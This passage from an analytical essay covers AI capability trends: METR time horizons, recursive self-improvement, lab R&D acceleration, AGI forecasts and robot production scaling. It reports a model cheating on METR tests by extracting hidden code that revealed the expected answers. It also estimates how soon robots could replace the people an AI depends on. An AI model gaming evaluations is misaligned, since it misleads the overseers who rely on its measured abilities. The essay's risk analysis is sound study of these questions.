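METR (2026) published the first four values in January, before it corrected an error that had raised recent results by up to 20%. The last value comes from a news report and is based on a newer set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

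Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure as about 3.6 months.

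The choice of doubling time matters less than it seems to. Going from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a working year requires between five and six doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in the spring of 2028 if each doubling took 89 days, in the summer of 2028 if it took 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it took seven months. Even if each doubling took two years, AI would reach them in 2038.

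METR has found it increasingly hard to measure the strongest models. If a model completes nearly every task, METR has little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

Cheating also makes the horizon hard to estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

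In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and some in which success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued, but that models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

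### Benchmarks and real work

METR warns that a two-hour task in its tests is one that a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee gets much more done in that time. Real work also seldom comes with clear instructions and automatic marking. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is therefore far less capable in practice than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

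His best evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own figures for the share of real research tasks that its agents completed by themselves.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Naam is clearly right about how low the horizon is, since 2.2 hours is a small fraction of the working week that GPT-6 Astra manages in METR's tests. But on these figures the horizon was still doubling about every five months. A working week is about four doublings from 2.2 hours, so at that rate the horizon on real work would be less than two years behind the horizon in the tests.

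AI looks much less impressive at 80% reliability, the standard Naam prefers. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates are very rough because both lie far outside the range OpenAI reported, but they fit his claim that reliable performance on real work is growing slowly. This matters for any job where somebody has to check everything that might be wrong.

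The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, which could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

### When AI speeds up AI research

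AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and the better AI that results can help with the next round, much as Good predicted. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that people use the term very differently. Some apply it to any such feedback, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. People who agree about what is happening inside an AI company can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

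In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead when progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each gain in ability to more than offset the rising difficulty of the next one.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen 700-fold since then. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

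a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% rise in another.

- a is the direct effect of greater efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. It is well below 1 in industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find.
- b is the effect of greater efficiency on what the AI can do.
- c is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of further improvements.

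Take some invented values, where a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so AI helps with its own improvement, but growth still slows unless the company adds people or computers. If c rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and growth would speed up by itself. The real values can change over time. For example, c could fall if AI produced ideas faster than the company's computers could test them.

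Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the AI industry is to self-sustaining acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since companies began using coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Epoch estimates that AI gains 14 points a year. At that rate, research would become about 3.3 times as productive each year, but self-sustaining acceleration would require about seven times.

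On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger. The calculation is rough because the 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The calculation also covers only what AI would achieve by itself. Companies are still adding chips and staff, so AI can improve quickly even if the condition is never met.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

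METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and thought most of it was now due to AI.

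That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. An index point may also represent a different amount of ability at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

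Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI had doubled the overall pace by making part of the work 12 times faster, that part would be only about 55% of the whole, and the rest would be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. The staff may also have overestimated how much AI helped them, as people often do when judging their own productivity.

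Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on a very important question. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold for automated research.

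Anthropic reported an even steeper change. It said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One researcher thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but doubted this would last.

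AI can already improve parts of its own software, but people decide what counts as an improvement. Klainerman thinks this is very different from a machine that improves itself. He compares it to biology, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living cell. He also asks what score a machine could have optimized that would have led it to invent calculus.

METR's results on judgement and the accounts of OpenAI's researchers support him, but his objection applies mainly to full automation. Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace with people still in charge. A system could also become dangerous through existing methods and many small improvements, without inventing anything like calculus.

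METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation relies too heavily on one year's data from one company. Over a longer period, shortages of electricity or money could slow the growth of computing power, on which algorithmic progress has historically depended.

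### Forecasts of AGI

The earliest well-known date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario was not a median forecast, and its lead author's median was 2028 when it appeared. OpenAI's date is a target for its own work.

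The remaining dates come from polls. For one of these, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned 170 people in 2012 and 2013.

| Source | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work | End of 2027 (scenario) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a text-only Turing test, handles language puzzles and school mathematics, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
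| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a longer Turing test with images and sound, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

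Much of the difference between these forecasts comes from their definitions. The two Metaculus questions are about the same technology, but the forecast for the one with the harder test is four years later. The institute's standard is much harder still, because an AI that was better than nearly every lawyer and programmer would fail if it were only mediocre at psychotherapy. OpenAI could therefore build its automated researcher by 2028 and the institute's panel could still be right.

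The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Some of the spread in forecasts is therefore noise in how people answer hard questions.

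People also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. But Naam's evidence suggests that forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks expect real work to change sooner than it will.

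Forecasters have a poor record on this question. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever anyone makes them. Their own median was 27 years away, and the institute's is 24. But at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, about four-fifths of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

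### What the dates change over a century

Nearly all these dates fall well before 2126. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose timeline is the longest in the table, gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Half of that probability falls before 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. Superintelligence might take longer, but Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years of AI that could carry out most professions.

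Disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore only modestly affects the risk this century. Suppose AGI would bring a 5% risk of existential catastrophe whenever it came. With the panel's 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, the risk would be 4%, compared with 5% if its arrival by then were certain. Someone who rejects the warnings about 2027 still needs another reason to think the risk over a hundred years is small, such as confidence that AI will be easy to control.

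The date matters much more for preparation. People would have about four years to learn how to check an AI system's goals, protect the computers that run essential services and agree on rules if AGI arrived in 2030, and about 24 years if it arrived in 2050. The extra time could change Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI safe. But it wouldn't reduce every part of the danger, because robots would probably be more capable by 2050 and AGI would probably depend less on people to keep it running.

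## How quickly capable robots could arrive

AI can finish software tasks that take a person a week, but it can't yet make breakfast without help. According to BusinessGhana, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the American company Physical Intelligence, said that the robot model it released in April 2026 couldn't make toast just from being told to, and that someone would have to walk it through the steps. An AI would need robots to run mines and power stations without people, so it matters how soon robots gain such skills and how quickly factories could then produce them.

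### Why physical skill has lagged

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play draughts like an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is a much more recent skill.

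A lack of training data is another problem. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording the forces and joint angles involved in washing up. Robotics companies have to create most of this data themselves, often by paying people to steer robots. Ten trillion words, a typical amount for training a large language model, would take about a billion hours to read aloud. A thousand people steering robots full-time would produce about two million hours of recordings a year. The comparison is crude, since an hour of video and movement holds more information than an hour of speech, but it shows why robot developers feel short of data.

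Small error rates also add up in physical work. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 20-step job 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A robot that packs 150 items an hour and gets 99% of them right still needs help about every 40 minutes. Humanoids also have to stop to recharge. Two of the better-known ones, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's NEO, run for about four hours on a battery.

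### From camera images to movement

Most of the leading systems, including Physical Intelligence's and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, are vision-language-action models. The model cuts each camera image into small patches and converts the patches and the words of an instruction into lists of numbers. A neural network combines these with the robot's joint positions and outputs a short sequence of movements, often about a second's worth, that specifies how far each joint should turn and when the gripper should close. The robot carries out some or all of them, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

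Some models pick each movement from a fixed set, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others start with random movements and refine them over several passes into a smooth path. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites methods of both kinds.

Developers usually begin with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, so it can recognise a mug before it has controlled an arm. An operator then steers a robot through a task, and the developers train the network to copy the movements. Copying can fail when a small mistake puts the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated. Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning, so that the robot also learns from its own attempts.

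Physical Intelligence trains one model on many robots and many tasks, hoping that skill at one will help with the others, as happened with language. According to The Decoder, its April model, π0.7, also learns from failed and clumsy attempts, which the company labels as such instead of throwing them away. While the robot works, a second model generates pictures of how the scene should look after the next step, for the robot to aim for.

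### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes "the first signs" of a robot model recombining old skills to solve new problems. In one test, π0.7 used a two-armed industrial robot to fold T-shirts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports less favorable results from an outside test of an earlier model, π0.5. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) and *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) report two other developers' results for their own models.

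| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts on a robot with no folding data | 80% |
| π0.5 | Simulated tasks that were not in its training | 24% |
| VLAct (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | Short one-armed tasks on a real robot, with training | 92.5% |
| VLAct | Two-armed tasks on a real robot | 72% |
| Pelican-Unify | 50 two-armed tasks in simulation | 93.5% |

We can't use these figures to rank the models, because every test was different. The high figures mostly come from tasks the models had practised, or from simulations, where nothing wears out. VLAct reports only ten trials of each real task, so a robot that succeeded every time could still have a true success rate as low as 74%.

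The averages also include tasks that a model never completed. On simulated tasks it had been trained on, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87% of the time, but it never fitted a part onto a square peg or placed cups on a holder. Pelican-Unify failed mostly at tasks such as hanging up mugs, which need tight alignment or steady contact. Much of what maintenance workers do with bolts, plugs and seals has the same requirements.

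Results can also depend on how someone words the instruction. π0.7 used an air fryer successfully in 5% of early attempts, and in 95% after one of its developers spent about half an hour improving the explanation. This is encouraging because the model already had the skill, but a robot working without people would have nobody to rephrase the request.

*Position* (2026) argues that success rates can't show whether these models understand anything about the physical world. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar cup may understand how weight and friction work, or the scene may resemble one in its training. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In its experiment, models that had learned to position the top block of a tower barely transferred the skill to a block at the side. The difference might not matter to a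 warehouse owner as long as the boxes get packed, but it would matter a great deal to an AI whose robots had to repair a flooded substation unlike anything in their training.

### What robots are paid to do

Factories worldwide already have 5 million robots, after companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) reports 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees globally and 1,066 in South Korea. But most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements in places built around them. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

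Humanoids are far fewer, and estimates of their number vary. The IFR's first count, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, covers only sales for industrial and professional use. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than twice as many humanoids for the same year, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different totals, and 千龙网's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026) gives a fourth from a Chinese industry report.

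| Who counted | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| IFR (professional use only) | 2025 | about 7,000 |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | January to June 2026 | over 22,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | January to June 2026 | over 30,000 |
| Chinese industry report (Chinese makers only) | January to June 2026 | over 40,000 |

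Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The market leader, Agibot, sells some robots with a humanlike torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree complains that these should not count.

All the counts show rapid growth, but little of it comes from robots doing useful work. In Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, reported in El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6% of humanoids went to entertainment and another 27% to research and data collection. Manufacturing received 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said carmakers were testing single-digit, or sometimes double-digit, numbers of humanoids per plant.

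The best-documented job done by humanoid robots is a pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts there over 11 months. That took 1,250 robot hours, or about 50 seconds per part. This was real factory work, but it was one narrow task, and a person working 40 hours a week would put in the same hours in less than eight months.

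Company targets far exceed current production. Tesla aims to make a million Optimus humanoids a year, and Figure's factory is meant to make 12,000. Unitree delivered 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and Tesla 150, according to TechRider's *Vânzările globale de roboți umanoizi în 2025*, while Arab48 cites an estimate of about 150 for Figure. Counterpoint credits Tesla with nearly 5% of the year's installations, or close to 800, perhaps because it counted robots in Tesla's own buildings. By either count, Tesla's target is more than a thousand times its 2025 output. Orders can also far exceed deliveries. The Chinese company UBTech had more than 13,000 orders for a companion robot it launched in June 2026, but expected to deliver at most 2,000 by the end of the year.

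Robots that earn money often still need people to help them remotely. One company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models says each new version has been faster and more reliable, reducing fatigue for its "remote intervention team", the staff who step in when a robot gets stuck.

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, has proposed that humanoids will be ready for mass use when they can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, given only spoken or written instructions. None of the results above shows a robot close to that standard.

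### Brooks's objection

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025), who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that the present approach will not make robots dexterous. Companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mainly by showing them what hands look like, he argues, but much of human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He cites an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it, then took about four times as long with numbed fingertips, although her eyes and muscles worked as well as before.

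More data of the wrong kind would not solve this. Brooks observes that the great successes of machine learning relied on earlier engineering that had put speech, images or text into a convenient form. Engineers have worked on recording speech for more than a century, but they have no comparable way to capture what fingers feel.

Brooks also worries about the safety of walking robots. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and hits the ground with 16 times the energy if it topples, so the safety of a small humanoid at a trade show is little evidence that a full-sized one would be safe in a kitchen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". He has a stake in the matter because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

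The best reply to doubts about robot dexterity is that robots may not need human hands. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Operators have also used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, the machine is good enough, and automating the work requires a good controller. Factories can also attach tools directly to robot arms, so that nothing has to grip them.

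In the T-shirt test, according to Physical Intelligence, π0.7 did about as well as experienced human operators who were folding shirts through that robot for the first time. This supports Damon Binder's argument because it suggests that software can already match a person's control for some tasks. But the operators also failed about one time in five, despite having folded shirts all their lives, which suggests that the hardware, or their unfamiliarity with it, was holding them back. Brooks is probably right that robots won't match human hands soon, but his argument is much weaker against the claim that they could run an industry designed for grippers.

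Brooks doesn't deny that claim for the longer term. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they won't look like people or today's models. He objects to investors' hopes for the next decade, and that objection doesn't apply to most of the century.

### Robots that build robots

If robots became good enough, they could help build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the British research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI first to make human workers more productive by directing them, and then robots to replace those workers. Robot factories could then build more robot factories, and output would grow by repeated doubling. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that factories using present technology could copy themselves about once a year. Far smaller machines, which nobody has built, might eventually do it in weeks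 or days.

If production starts at N robots a year and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

N × 2^(t/T)

Counterpoint expects deliveries of more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Going from 50,000 a year to one billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or about 14.3 doublings. How long this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time, T.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to reach one billion a year |
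|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022 to 2025 | 7 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022 to 2025 | 12 |
| 1 year | Binder's fully automated economy | 14 |
| 2 years | Roughly the same economy without fossil fuels | 29 |
| 8 years | Robotic arms, 2022 to 2025 | 117 |

Elon Musk claims that humanoids will outnumber people by 2040, which would require production to double about every ten months for 14 years. The dispute over how many humanoids exist now hardly affects that estimate, since starting with twice as many would require only one fewer doubling. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which implies a doubling every 13 months.

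The figures for humanoids, four-legged robots and arms come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the six-month figure, because a tiny number is easy to double and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

Those three trends also describe people building robots, but the model requires robots to build robots. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* reports that UBTech has opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids. But assembly is only the last step, and other companies still make the gears, motors and chips.

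Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tried to include those earlier steps. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into a ton of aluminium. He then applied von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. With robots in place of workers, Binder estimates that the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

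Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers. Binder calculates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest.

The calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks such growth is physically absurd, but it assumes the hardest part, which is that an AI able to do all human intellectual work could also control a robot. Binder argues that it could, because many remote jobs need spatial reasoning and quick reactions. But a remote worker, unlike an AI, has spent a lifetime in a body. If Binder is wrong, the doubling might not start until long after AGI arrives.

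He also considers a case in which people still have to do one task in 20. He thinks production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. That is only 4.3 doublings of the whole economy, but robot production starts from almost nothing, so it could double many more times before the economy reached that limit.

### Gears, factories and wartime records

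Denain and Rivière looked for the part that would run out first if demand for humanoids surged. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not be a problem. The world already makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

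Suppliers can make more reducers, because these parts need far less precise manufacturing than chips. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold if suppliers rushed. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. At the same output per factory, producing a billion a year would take 2,000 such factories, covering roughly the area of Hong Kong.

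Raw materials look less restrictive. An Optimus robot weighs 57 kilograms, so a billion would weigh 57 million tonnes, less than half the weight of the cars the world makes each year. Binder told Forethought that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth, and his article names cheap oil as the one resource that would truly run short. Control of particular materials could still cause delays. China produces about 60% of the world's rare earths, which are used in robot motor magnets.

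Electricity would be harder to supply. A billion robots each using 500 watts around the clock would need about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a sixth of the electricity the world uses now. The factories and the AI controlling the robots would need more on top of that. In Binder's model, electricity supply takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

Price would probably not be much of an obstacle once robots could do the work. Brooks argues that robots can't get cheaper the way chips did, because they still have to lift loads. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he suggested a fourfold fall in price at best. But Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked nonstop. If it worked half as fast as a person for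 eight hours a day, it would do so in 250 days.

Wartime production is the best test of how fast factories can respond to sudden demand. Denain and Rivière report the factor by which annual output grew before and after the shock.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
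| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

Output that grows 2.8-fold a year doubles every eight months, so the faster doubling times in the model have happened before, but they did not last. A 20,000-fold increase at that rate would take nearly ten years, far longer than the United States was at war. Wartime governments also had car factories ready to convert.

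Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. If output then doubled every year, it would reach a billion a year between 2037 and 2040. The estimate assumes that ordinary managers and workers expand production without help from superintelligence or the robots themselves. The 2027 starting date is also an assumption and already looks too early. Each year of delay would push the later dates back by about a year.

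An AI would need far fewer than a billion robots to replace the people it depends on. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. If 50 million robots could replace them, and production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories would have made that many by 2035. If production doubled every two years, it would take until about 2043. Robots like today's couldn't do most of those jobs, so over a century the obstacle is more likely to be skill than production. Nobody could build such a fleet in secret, and people would have years to notice it, but they would probably be ordering the robots themselves.
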